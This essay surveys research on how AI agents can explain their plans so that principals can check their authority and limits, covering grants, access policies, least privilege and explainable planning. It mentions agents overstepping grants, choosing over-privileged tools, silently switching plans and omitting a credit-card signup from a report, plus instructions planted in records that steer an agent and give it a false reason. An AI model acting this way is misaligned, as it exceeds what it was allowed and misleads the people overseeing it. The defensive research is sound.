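# Getting an AI agent to explain its plan so that people can verify its authority and limits: why this remains hard

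## What an agent has to explain, and what verifying it would take

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as sending mail, running code or paying for goods, on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. It is built around a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and its other parts turn the model's output into actions. Because the agent chooses its own steps, the principal cannot tell from the request alone what will happen. An obvious remedy is to have the agent explain what it is going to do, what gives it the authority to do so, and what it will not do. Agents readily produce such explanations, but getting one that the principal can check is much harder.

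Standards bodies treat the matter as unsettled. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how an agent might prove its authority to perform a specific action and convey the intent of its actions. They also asked how to limit an agent to the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), offers a summary of the replies and lists a draft project description as work still to come.

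### How an agent works

Unlike a chatbot, which answers and stops, an agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates this with an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, categorises the expense and files it. Then the employer's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not have the cap amount, so it asks whether it may fetch the expense policy from the shared drive, a step neither it nor the employee had planned at the start. It then revises its plan using what it reads.

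Anthropic divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails the model operates under. The tools are the services it can use, such as mail or expense software. The environment determines which files and systems the agent can reach. An agent can also give parts of its task to other agents that work in parallel, so the principal may no longer have a single sequence of actions to follow.

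All this changes what there is to explain. A credit-scoring model takes an input *x* and returns one output *y* = *f*(*x*), and an explanation of it concerns that one decision. An agent, as *From Features to Actions* (2026) puts it formally, produces a trajectory

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T),

where s_t is the agent's internal state at step t, a_t the action it takes and o_t what it observes in return. Success and failure belong to the whole trajectory. Mailing a report may be routine or may be a leak, depending on which records went into it five steps earlier. An explanation given in advance has a further handicap, since none of the observations exist yet. The most an agent can offer at that point is a set of intended actions, with their order and some conditions.

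The principal has usually given away more authority than they noticed. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) points out that because agents interpret vague instructions in everyday language, users hand over considerable authority over how to carry out a task along with the task itself. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a later post from the same project, warns that an agent with broad instructions may try several paths to its goal and use tools or data that nobody expected. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation to include a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability, clear roles and boundaries, and clarity of intent, but a one-line request to an assistant spells out almost none of these.

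### A report for Alice

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys the rules and mechanisms that decide which resources an agent may use. In its example, a principal asks an assistant to prepare a report from approved records and, after a review, send it to one named recipient, Alice. The assistant can process the records locally or on an outside ("hosted") service, and it delegates the review to another agent. The table follows the paper's meanings of authority, permission, grant and approval.

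| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The actions the agent intends to take towards a goal, with their order and conditions | Read the records, summarise them locally, get a review, mail the result to Alice |
| Authority | The full range of resources an agent or person may use and effects they may produce | The principal may open the whole archive and write to anyone |
| Grant | The part of the principal's authority that the agent receives for a task, with its conditions | The approved records, and one reviewed report to Alice |
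| Permission | One specific operation or access that a policy allows | Reading one folder |
| Approval | A person's explicit yes to a particular plan or action | A yes to sending this draft |
| Constraint | A limit on what the agent may do, such as a prohibition, a budget, an obligation or a deadline | No copies to anyone else |

An action beyond what the task authorised is overreach, whether or not it looks useful.

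Having a tool is different from having permission to use it. The assistant's mail program can reach any address, but the assistant has permission to write to only one. Permission for one step also doesn't carry over to the next, so someone who may read a document may still have no right to transmit it. Zhou and Zhang identify four boundaries in the example that each need a separate decision: reading the records, sharing the draft with the reviewing agent, disclosing the records to the hosted service, and releasing the report outside the organisation. The choice between local and hosted processing therefore changes how much authority the job requires, even though it looks like a technical detail.

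### Explanation, authorisation and approval

The principal has three questions for the assistant. The answer to "What will you do?" is a prediction of the assistant's conduct. The answer to "What entitles you to do it?" depends on a grant of authority, which exists outside the assistant and stays the same whatever the assistant writes about it. No list of intended steps can answer "What will you not do?", because that question covers every action the assistant could take but has not listed. A plan that mentions only Alice, for example, does not rule out sending a copy to Bob. To rule that out, the principal needs a constraint and something that enforces it.

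Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, separate explanation from authorisation, which people easily confuse because a good reason for an action sounds a lot like a right to take it. They observe that an agent's rationale can sound reasonable while it refers to the wrong resource, leaves out an external destination, understates the risk, or hides the influence of an untrusted document. In their design, the agent fills in a form for each proposed action: its purpose, the tool, the policy it relies on, the expected effect and destination, the level of risk, any uncertainty, and any untrusted material the decision depends on. A server treats the entries as unproven claims and compares the enforceable ones with facts it holds independently. A contradiction blocks the action, and missing or uncertain evidence sends it to a person. Even if everything matches, the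 action still has to pass the ordinary access controls, so an explanation can lead to an action being blocked but can't give the agent authority it lacked.

Approval differs from both. It is the event of a person saying yes, which can permit a sensitive step or enlarge the grant. Many authorised actions need no fresh approval because the grant already covers them. A yes counts only if the person giving it is entitled to do so. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow in which a source must answer "yes" or "no" to whether the draft is approved for release. The strict format doesn't establish that the source has the authority to decide. They make the same distinction in an example with Alice and Bob, where two texts reach the assistant in much the same form. A trusted directory supplies Alice's address, which helps the assistant carry out the grant. A retrieved document contains a request to send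 Bob a copy, which would be a new disclosure that the document has no standing to authorise.

An approval also covers only what the assistant described. If the assistant says it will process data locally and the principal agrees, the principal has not approved an upload.

### What must hold for an explanation to verify anything

Suppose the assistant explains its plan for Alice's report. The principal can rely on the explanation only if seven things are true, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

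1. *The limits express what the principal wants.* The written rules let the assistant use any contracted supplier. The principal had meant the records to stay in the building, but a program that compares plans with the rules passes the upload.
2. *The principal can understand the plan.* Company policy allows outside processing if the principal agrees. The plan gives only the product name of the hosted service, the principal takes it for a program on the office computer, and agrees.
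3. *The authorisation claimed is real.* The assistant cites a grant that the company withdrew that morning.
4. *The reasons given are the real ones.* The assistant puts its choice of the hosted service down to accuracy. In fact a line that an attacker planted in one of the records steered it there. An explanation that reports the factors which actually produced a decision is called faithful, and this one is not.
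5. *The agent does what it said.* Local processing crashes on a large file, and the assistant switches to the hosted service without a word.
6. *The plan fits the limits.* The plan passes the draft to a reviewing agent, while the grant covers reading the records and not showing them to anyone else. However honest the plan, carrying it out is overreach.
7. *Someone or something checks.* Nobody compares the plan with anything. The report may still reach Alice and only Alice, but then the principal was lucky, and the explanation verified nothing.

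Strength in one place does not make up for weakness in another. A beautifully clear plan with a withdrawn grant behind it is still unauthorised, and clarity may even make matters worse by putting the principal at ease. The arithmetic is unkind too. If each of the seven held 95 times in 100, and the failures were independent, all of them would hold together only about 70 times in 100. (The figures are invented, and real failures will often come in clusters: one planted instruction can redirect the plan and also supply a false reason for it.)

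A restriction can also disappear when one component hands over to another. In a case Zhou and Zhang describe, the user permits the assistant to send a particular summary to Alice, and the structured policy correctly records both the content and the recipient. The system then issues a credential, a digital token that carries only a general permission to send mail. The mail service correctly validates the token, but it would also do so for a message to Bob. If the assistant had explained its limits by pointing to the policy, it would have described the policy accurately, but nothing would have enforced those limits when it sent the email.

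Identity also matters, because each grant of authority belongs to somebody. NIST criticises the common practice of giving an agent the user's own login. The records then list the agent's actions as the user's, and nobody can later tell which actions the agent took or under what authority.

### Before, during and after the action

In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) sort what an agent has to convey partly by when the person needs it. Before the agent acts, the person needs to know what it can do and what it is about to do. While it works, they need to know what it is doing. Afterwards, they need to know whether it achieved the goal and whether it changed anything else. None of these accounts can replace another. For example, an agent that books a flight might also sign the user up for a credit card to get a better deal. If its closing message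 said only that the flight was booked, the message would be true but would leave out the credit card.

The account an agent gives before acting is the most valuable, because the principal can still prevent the action. It also shows whether the agent understood the request. Bansal and colleagues imagine a user who asks for a business trip and gets a holiday at a luxury resort far from the meeting. The user had stated the goal but also needed a way to verify how the agent had interpreted it. Some products now provide this. Anthropic's coding agent has a mode that shows the user the whole plan to review, edit and approve before the agent acts, instead of asking for permission at every step.

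But the plan is also least complete then. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may discover a resource or choose a different tool only after seeing intermediate results. For Alice's report, a useful advance explanation would have to state whether the assistant will stop and ask or go elsewhere if local processing fails.

The facts behind the explanation can change once work is under way. Alice may change jobs, or the principal may withdraw approval while the message waits in a queue. If the mail service never confirms delivery, the assistant cannot know whether the report went out and should say that the outcome is unknown. If it instead declares failure and tries again, it may send the report twice.

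A complete record of what an agent did can still be of little use to the principal. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a synthesis by an international group of researchers, distinguishes auditability, whether people can reconstruct an agent's actions, from legibility, whether people can understand them. A log of every tool call might make the actions auditable without helping the principal understand them. Even a legible record comes too late for some purposes. It can show who was responsible and which limit needs tightening, but changing the assistant's permissions won't retrieve a report that has already gone to Bob.

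## Turning a request into limits that can be checked

To check a plan, a person or a program has to compare it with something, and a request in ordinary language seldom offers much to compare it with. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, who gets money regularly, so the agent should simply make the payment. But the user may also have a new colleague named Bob, and a plan to pay the colleague would match the request equally well. The user has limits in mind, or would recognise them if asked, but somebody still has to write them down in a form that can be checked against a plan.

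### From request to grant

AgentSpec is a small language for writing such limits by hand. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to test, and what to do if the condition holds. For the transfer, the event is a payment, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to stop and ask the user. A program can apply this rule the same way every time, but somebody has to supply the function that decides whether a given Bob is family and the list that function uses. In tests with an agent that controls a robot arm, a rule against pouring liquid onto the wrong things relied on a list of objects that may get wet, which included houseplants but not laptops. Under hand-written rules, the agent carried out none of the hazardous instructions, while its success rate on safe ones fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%.

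Writing rules by hand is slow, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them from examples. On the robot tasks, its rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so they rarely stopped anything harmless but missed nearly three hazards in ten. Newer models would probably write better rules, but someone would still have to specify which Bob a request refers to.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a model writes a new policy for every request. The model receives the request, the documentation of the available tools, and any context the developer has marked as trusted, such as user names and email addresses. Conseca withholds the contents of emails and files from the model because an attacker could have planted instructions there. The policy lists constraints on the tools, each with a reason in plain English,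 and an ordinary program enforces them.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work mail and answer anything urgent. The resulting policy forbids deleting mail. It allows sending if the sender is Alice, the recipient has an address at her company, and the subject line contains the word "urgent". A program can check these rules, but they don't quite match what Alice asked for. If a colleague writes to her under the subject "server room flooding", the policy blocks a reply under the same subject. The English reason given beside the recipient constraint limits recipients to people on the work address list, but the constraint itself accepts any address at the company. If Alice had approved the policy after reading only the reasons, she would have agreed to a narrower set of recipients than the program allows. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to make sure that the reasons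 match the constraints.

The agent finished an average of 12 out of 20 office tasks with Conseca and 14 with no policy. It finished none under a fixed policy that forbade every change. Tsai and Bagdasarian call two of Conseca's limitations fundamental. A policy can only be as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants, and the model cannot foresee steps that depend on material it is not allowed to read. For example, if Alice tells the agent to do whatever her manager's email asks, her request contains almost no limits to extract.

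*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) handles requests like that by letting the policy change as the agent learns more. For example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. A model reads the request and writes an initial policy that permits only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding those tools. A solver, a program that answers questions of logic exactly, then compares the tool calls the two policies allow. The new policy needs approval if it allows any call that the old one did not. Otherwise it takes effect at once. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted attacks, only 6% of the updates needed approval.

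The solver can determine exactly whether a policy has come to allow more than before, but not whether the first policy was right. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is benign and expect the model to translate it accurately into a policy. They acknowledge that an ambiguous task can result in a policy that allows more than the task needs.

MiniScope, which Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe, starts from the plan. The agent submits the tool calls it intends to make. Services such as Gmail publish which operations each of their "scopes" covers, a scope being a bundle of operations that a user can open to an outside program. MiniScope then looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers the whole plan:

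minimise Σ cost(v) · x_v, so that at least one selected scope allows each call in the plan.

Here x_v is 1 if the program selects scope v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of operations the scope permits. The user then sees the result and can allow it once, for the session, always, or not at all.

Zhu and colleagues used this calculation to find six connectors between ChatGPT or Claude and other services that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting mail, although the interface advertised only reading. But scopes are coarse, so permission to post on Slack typically covers everyone in the workspace, even if the plan names one person. MiniScope also treats the user's answer as the ground truth, so it has no other way to check whether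 the user wanted the step.

Asking takes up the user's time, so other systems try to predict the answer. Zhou and Zhang describe one that learns which data a person is willing to share in which context. Another, Janus, applies the user's standing rules first and passes whatever they do not settle to an assistant, which can consult the user. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, points out that a preference is not an authorisation. A user who asks for a ride to the airport has given the agent a task that requires spending money, but may still want it to ask before paying. Being usually willing to share a calendar does not make the calendar part of today's task. A good prediction can help the agent decide when to ask, but it does not give the agent permission.

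It is hard to say which of these approaches works best, because the results above come from different tasks and measure different things. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) observes that the field has no agreed criteria for judging the approaches, and proposes measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

### Matching a rule to the tools it covers

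Even when a user states a limit as plain as "never delete anything", a program can enforce it only if it knows which tools delete things, and the tools' names do not always make this clear. Yan tested whether a language model could sort tools by consequences that ordinary people recognise, such as spending, sending and deleting. The tools came from servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for how agents find and call tools. Three people independently labelled 120 of them. Yan used 20 to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test the model.

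On the 100 unseen tools, the model gave exactly the same set of action labels as the people for 69.0%. It agreed with them on the main action for 90.0%, a looser measure that ignores missing or extra secondary labels. The model did much better than simpler methods. On all 120 tools, it reproduced the full set of labels for 72.5%, compared with 43.3% for keyword matching.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The model's labels let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have let through. Referring low-confidence cases to the user reduced the share wrongly let through to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The improvement was limited because only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold. When Yan classified ten difficult tools ten times each, the action labels changed between runs for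 five of them, but for none of the ten clear tools.

The test set deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rate on an ordinary collection may well be lower. But the people and the model saw only each tool's name, description and input format. If a description left out that the tool deletes old files, the people and the model could agree on the wrong label. Yan also did not test descriptions written to mislead, and concludes that the classifier is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

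### Following the rules and doing what was wanted

Someone can at least discover these errors by running the tool and seeing that it deletes files, and then correct the label. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue that the question users care about most can't be checked this way. They distinguish rule-conformance, whether an action stays within explicit limits, from intent-fidelity, whether it is what the user actually wanted. Rule-conformance has a yes or no answer. For example, a system can predict that a purchase will stay under budget and then check the bill. A system can also estimate intent before acting, but it can never definitively confirm that estimate afterwards, because nobody can observe the user's state of mind. Bhatia and Neuman argue that no check of intent can be definitive because intent has no formal definition. Their argument does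 not rely on the mathematical results about what programs can decide.

Bhatia and Neuman therefore object to the name of Verifiable Intent, though not to its engineering. Mastercard and Google released this open standard for purchases by agents in early 2026. It cryptographically ties a purchase to a person's authorisation, including the amount, the merchant and the time window. It also carries the user's open-ended instructions, without claiming that cryptography enforces them. The standard can therefore verify that a purchase kept to the signed limits. They worry that auditors, regulators and users will take the name to mean that it also solves the harder problem of verifying that the purchase was what the buyer wanted.

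They would have systems report two separate results: a pass or fail for the rules, and an openly uncertain score for intent. Sooner or later, though, the system must either act or stop, so the score needs a cutoff, and they see three problems with setting one:

- *Scaling the cutoff to risk.* Riskier actions should require more confidence, but designers need some measure of risk. Bhatia and Neuman would base it mainly on reversibility, so that an action nobody can undo needs the highest score.
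- *Calibrating it.* Designers would normally tune a cutoff by comparing scores with outcomes. Here they have no record of what users truly intended, only of what users accepted, and people accept a good deal that they did not ask for.
- *Interrupting people.* A strict cutoff looks safe, but it produces constant requests for confirmation, and users learn to click through them.

An agent can learn from what the user says afterwards, but this works better for some mistakes than for others. A principal who orders a report for Alice will probably be satisfied if a good one reaches her, and may never find out that the records passed through an outside service. The principal's satisfaction is therefore no evidence about the upload. Complaints are more informative. A user who got a resort holiday instead of a business trip can say at once that the agent misunderstood. Hindsight distorts some complaints,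 since people also blame an agent for reasonable choices that turned out badly. Still, a gross misreading of the request usually comes to light, so "never confirmed" is too strong a description of what users can report in such cases. Feedback cannot show that the agent acted correctly when nobody complained.

The agent could also ask before acting. Suppose it asks whether it may send the records to an outside company, and the principal says no. The principal may never have considered this before, but the answer sets a limit either way, and people can later check the log to see whether the agent kept to it. If the principal understood the question, the answer is all the evidence anyone needs on that one point. Progent's results suggest how much asking a person can help. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every proposed expansion, none of the planted attacks on AgentDojo succeeded,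 compared with 1.0% when the system approved every expansion automatically. But the benchmark's designers had decided in advance what counted as an attack, and nobody does that for an everyday request.

An agent can also only ask about something it has noticed. If it picks the wrong Bob without noticing the ambiguity, it won't ask which one the user meant. Users' answers can be poor too. In Yan's experiment with 113 people, participants approved many actions that went beyond the assigned task. So a user and an agent can turn intent into rules a piece at a time until the user runs out of patience, and the rest remains an estimate. That is a good reason to keep the two results apart, as Bhatia and Neuman recommend.

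### Several plans for one task

Clear limits still leave the agent a choice between plans that need different permissions. Zhou and Zhang express this formally. Let Π_q(g) be the candidate plans that achieve a goal g to at least a quality q. Let A(π) be the permissions that a plan π requires, and G the permissions available under the grant. The agent then looks for a plan such that

π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G.

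The plan must do the job well enough and need nothing outside the grant. More than one plan may qualify. In the report example, suppose the principal has granted all five permissions below. The local plan uses only the approved records, while the hosted plan also uses the wider archive.

| Permission in G | Local plan | Hosted plan |
|---|---|---|
| Read the approved records | Needed | Needed |
| Read the wider archive | Not needed | Needed |
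| Send records to the hosted service | Not needed | Needed |
| Show the draft to the reviewing agent | Needed | Needed |
| Mail the report to Alice | Needed | Needed |

Both plans satisfy A(π) ⊆ G, and suppose that both produce a good enough report. The hosted plan is still more intrusive because it needs all three of the local plan's permissions plus two more. If the assistant proposes only the hosted plan, a program such as MiniScope will correctly find that the plan requires all five permissions, even though the task does not. The principal sees no unnecessary permissions in the request and has no way of knowing that three would have been enough.

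The comparison changes with G and q. If the principal removes the hosted service from the grant, only the local plan fits. If the report requires an analysis that the office computer cannot run, the local plan is no longer in Π_q(g), and the assistant has to request the wider access or offer a simpler report. People rarely say how good a result has to be, so an agent can often justify the more intrusive plan by assuming a demanding standard. The principal can challenge that assumption only if the agent states it when explaining the plan.

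Agents do not reliably choose the less intrusive option unprompted. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which 6 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. They write that the part of an agent that plans usually lacks information about how much authority each option would require and how much the agent already has. Their example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code. One common type of access token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. Summarising the open issues in a single repository requires only two read-only tools. A narrower token would cover that task, but the user might next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

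Parkinson and colleagues propose charging an agent for authority, at prices its planner can see. The agent would start with very little authority and buy more from a budget, within bounds set by the owner, and the extra authority would expire. Reading might cost 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The price would also rise as the agent approached a forbidden combination, such as being able to handle untrusted content, handle sensitive data and send things out. Holding one of these three abilities would multiply the price by 1.5, holding two would multiply it by 3, and the system would refuse the third. They have not yet tested this design, and the refusal could be awkward. An assistant that had read confidential records and one untrusted document could no longer mail the report to Alice, even if the principal had clearly asked for it.

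A price list also assumes that someone can tell which of two grants is larger. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined this using the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. Xu counted one grant as smaller than another if the other allowed all the same operations and more. By that test, between 29.8% and 33.3% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's services, had no single smallest sufficient grant. For Google, the figure was 3.2%. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the figures do not measure how often working agents run into this problem.

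One of the Google cases concerns reading basic information about a project in BigQuery, a database service. Either of two scopes is enough. The first covers 286 operations across 10 services, including some that can change data. The second is read-only but covers 565 operations across 27 services. MiniScope's scoring method would favour the first scope because it allows fewer operations. Someone worried about damage would choose the read-only scope, though someone worried about leaks might not.

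Xu also had six leading models choose from sets of sufficient grants. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, no other option was simply the chosen grant with some operations removed. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option did at least as well on all four of Xu's measures of risk: the number of operations, the number of operations that change data, the services within reach and the administrative powers. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

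## Explaining a plan to someone who pictures the task differently

A principal who sees only the hosted plan for Alice's report may assume that the office computer could do the job and ask why the assistant wants to upload the records. The assistant may have a good answer if it knows something about the file that the principal does not. Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI that builds programs to find sequences of actions, have developed fairly exact methods for this kind of conversation.

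### From expert systems to explainable planning

The early work concerned expert systems, which reasoned with rules written by specialists. A user of MYCIN, a medical system from the 1970s, could ask why it was requesting a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it would display the rules it was using. Seeing the rules mostly helps someone debugging the program. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) contrasts accounts of how an algorithm works with everyday explanations, which describe the knowledge that led to the decision.

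Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, set out what a planner should be able to explain. They dismiss "because it got me closer to the goal" as a statement of the obvious. Someone who asks for an explanation, they argue, wants a piece of knowledge that they think the system has and they lack. A user should be able to ask the planner:

- why it did something
- why it didn't do something else
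- why its choice is cheaper, safer or more efficient than the user's
- why it can't do what the user wants
- why it has to replan now
- why it doesn't have to, although something unexpected has happened

Sometimes the reason for an action is that it makes a later one possible. In one example, a planner for an electricity network reverses the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. The step looks pointless until someone explains that it prepares for the evening peak, when the load will be too heavy to reconfigure the network. In a short plan the user can usually see such links without help, so a user who asks "why did you do that?" tends to mean "I would have done something else".

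### Planning models and explicable plans

A planning model M consists of facts that can be true or false, an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), which must be true before the agent can take it. It also has effects, which make some facts true, eff⁺(a), and others false, eff⁻(a), and a cost c_a. Taking a in state s leads to the state

s′ = (s ∪ eff⁺(a)) \ eff⁻(a), provided that pre(a) ⊆ s.

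A plan π is a sequence of actions. Its cost C(π, M) is the sum of the actions' costs if the plan reaches the goal in M, and infinite otherwise. The plan is optimal if its cost equals C\*(M), the lowest cost of any plan in M. In the report example, "summarise locally" might require the file to be within the local tool's size limit, and its effect would be that a summary exists.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) distinguish the model the agent plans with, M_agent, from the model in the person's head, M_person. A plan that is optimal in M_agent can look wasteful or impossible in M_person. The agent can then switch to an explicable plan, which works in M_agent and already makes sense to the person because its cost in M_person is close to that of the best plan there, C\*(M_person). Or it can keep its plan and explain it, correcting M_person until the plan makes sense there.

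Explicable plans can be inefficient. In the simulated rescue missions of the 2018 study, the robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed explanations of 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction, while fully explicable plans had a cost of 16 and needed none. Explicable plans can also hinder verification, because they fit what the observer believes even if it is false, so the observer may never discover the mistake.

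### Asking for the alternative

A contrastive question has the form "why A rather than B?" Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people plans from three planning problems and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why", and about 90% of the total were contrastive questions about a particular choice in the plan. In the most common type, with 75 questions, people asked why the plan included an action rather than leaving it out.

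Krarup and colleagues answer such questions by turning the foil into a constraint φ and adding it to the planning model. Any plan for the restricted model also works in the original model and satisfies φ. To force an action into the plan, they add a marker fact that only this action makes true, and add the marker to the goal. To keep an action out, they start with a marker that the action would delete, and require the marker to remain at the end. The ordinary planner then solves the restricted problem, and the user sees the new plan beside the original with the differences highlighted.

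In one example, a user asks about a plan for two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry. The user wants to know why Tom sets up a shelf eight minutes into the plan when Jerry won't need it until the end. If that step is moved at least eight minutes later, Tom is in Jerry's way when Jerry arrives, and the delivery finishes 7.5 minutes later than before. The user can accept this or add another constraint and try again.

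The method suits the principal's question about the upload, "Why send the records out rather than keep them here?" It turns the question into a ban on any action that sends the records outside. Suppose the planner then finds a plan that splits the file into parts and summarises each part locally. This plan scores 14 and the hosted plan scores 10, where lower is better (the figures are invented). The principal now sees a less intrusive plan that the assistant had not proposed, and knows how much worse it scores.

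This only works if the planner makes real use of the action the user suggests. Fox and colleagues note that a planner told to include the action may do so, immediately undo it and continue with the original plan. Forbidding the planner to return to the earlier state doesn't help much, since it can take a few more steps and rejoin the old plan later. Krarup and colleagues likewise cannot yet guarantee that the suggested action does anything useful in the new plan.

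The planner may also fail to find an alternative. In 840 tests with randomly generated questions, it failed to solve 86 of the restricted problems in the time allowed. Some of those may have been unsolvable and others just hard. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, studies planning for systems that mix discrete choices with continuous change, such as a moving car. No algorithm can settle every such planning problem, so a failed search does not show that the user's alternative is impossible. Sarwar therefore adds a separate analysis that tries to prove, within set bounds, that no plan exists. "I found no way to do this locally" is a weaker claim than "there is no way to do this locally", and a principal deciding whether to widen an assistant's grant should know which claim the assistant is making.

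*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested whether people benefit from contrastive answers. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, the designer specifies what the agent can believe, which goals it can pursue and how it can achieve each goal. The agent commits to one of these options, which becomes its intention. The options form a tree. For example, an agent whose goal is to get coffee can use a staff card in the kitchen, visit Ann's office if she is in, or pay at a shop.

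Suppose it starts by fetching its own staff card. A full answer to "why?" has six parts:

- It wants kitchen coffee.
- Its own card is available.
- A staff card of some kind is available.
- Ann is out.
- It prefers its own card to a colleague's.
- It prefers the kitchen to the shop.

If the user asks why the program didn't fetch a colleague's card, it drops everything that applies equally to both choices. The remaining explanation is that its own card is available and it prefers to use that one.

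Winikoff collected 161 responses to an online survey and analysed the 104 that passed checks on attention and consistency. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each, and received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. They trusted the systems about half a point more, on a five-point scale, with contrastive explanations than with full ones. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received no explanation.

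Preferences were also mixed, with people preferring the contrastive version in two situations and the full version in two others. In one situation where they preferred the full version, the contrastive one compared using a spatula with tossing the pancake in the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff suspects that participants had never considered tossing it. The survey measured trust in systems that were behaving properly. A principal also needs explanations that lower trust when the plan is bad, which the survey did not test.

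### Correcting the person's model

A contrastive question leaves it to the user to find the misunderstanding. In model reconciliation, the agent looks for it. Chakraborti and colleagues define the problem as follows. Given a plan π that is optimal in M_agent, find the smallest set of corrections E such that

C(π, M_person + E) = C\*(M_person + E),

where every correction brings M_person closer to M_agent. The search starts from the person's model and tries one correction, then two, and so on, solving the planning problem again each time. It stops at the first model in which π is optimal.

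In the report example, with invented costs, the principal believes that reading the records costs 1, the review 2 and mailing the report 1. The principal also believes that summarising the whole file locally costs 2, using the hosted service 6, and splitting the file to work on it in parts 9. In the assistant's model, the review costs 3 instead of 2, the hosted service costs 5 instead of 6, and the file exceeds the local tool's limit. The table gives each plan's total cost in the principal's model after each of these three corrections is made on its own.

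| Correction | Whole file, locally | Hosted service | In parts, locally | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 13 | Whole file, locally |
| The review costs 3 | 7 | 11 | 14 | Whole file, locally |
| The hosted service costs 5 | 6 | 9 | 13 | Whole file, locally |
| The file exceeds the local limit | Impossible | 10 | 13 | Hosted service |

The file size is enough by itself, so the assistant says only that the file is too big for the local tool. The principal is still wrong about the review and the price of the service, but those errors happen to cancel out, so the principal expects the correct total of 10.

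Short explanations like this one can stop working when the user learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it will topple over. Tucking the arm also makes it crouch, but the user knows none of this. Telling the user that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify a plan in which the robot tucks its arm and then moves. But if the user later learns that moving also requires crouching, the plan will seem to lack a crouching step. A slightly longer explanation tells the user both that moving requires crouching and that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch, so no further correction can make the plan look wrong.

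An agent could avoid the search by listing every difference between its model of the task and the person's, but the relevant ones would then be hard to pick out. In tests on block-stacking problems with ten differences, two or three corrections were enough. Finding the right corrections can be slow, because ten differences give 1,024 possible sets. On one problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

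### Sensible and still unauthorised

The calculation in the table does not take the grant into account. If the grant does not allow the assistant to send records to the hosted service, the plan is overreach, but the numbers are the same and the hosted service is still cheapest. Reconciliation has therefore shown only that the plan is a sensible way to get the report written.

A designer could make permission a precondition of uploading. The hosted plan would then be impossible without permission, and the assistant would propose splitting the file, at a cost of 14 in its own model. But the result depends on whether the permission information in that model is accurate. If the company withdrew permission that morning and the model is out of date, the search may produce "you are allowed to upload this" as a correction for a principal who correctly believes the opposite. Answers to contrastive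 questions about permission ("why may you upload this file and not that one?") have the same weakness unless they come from the policy itself.

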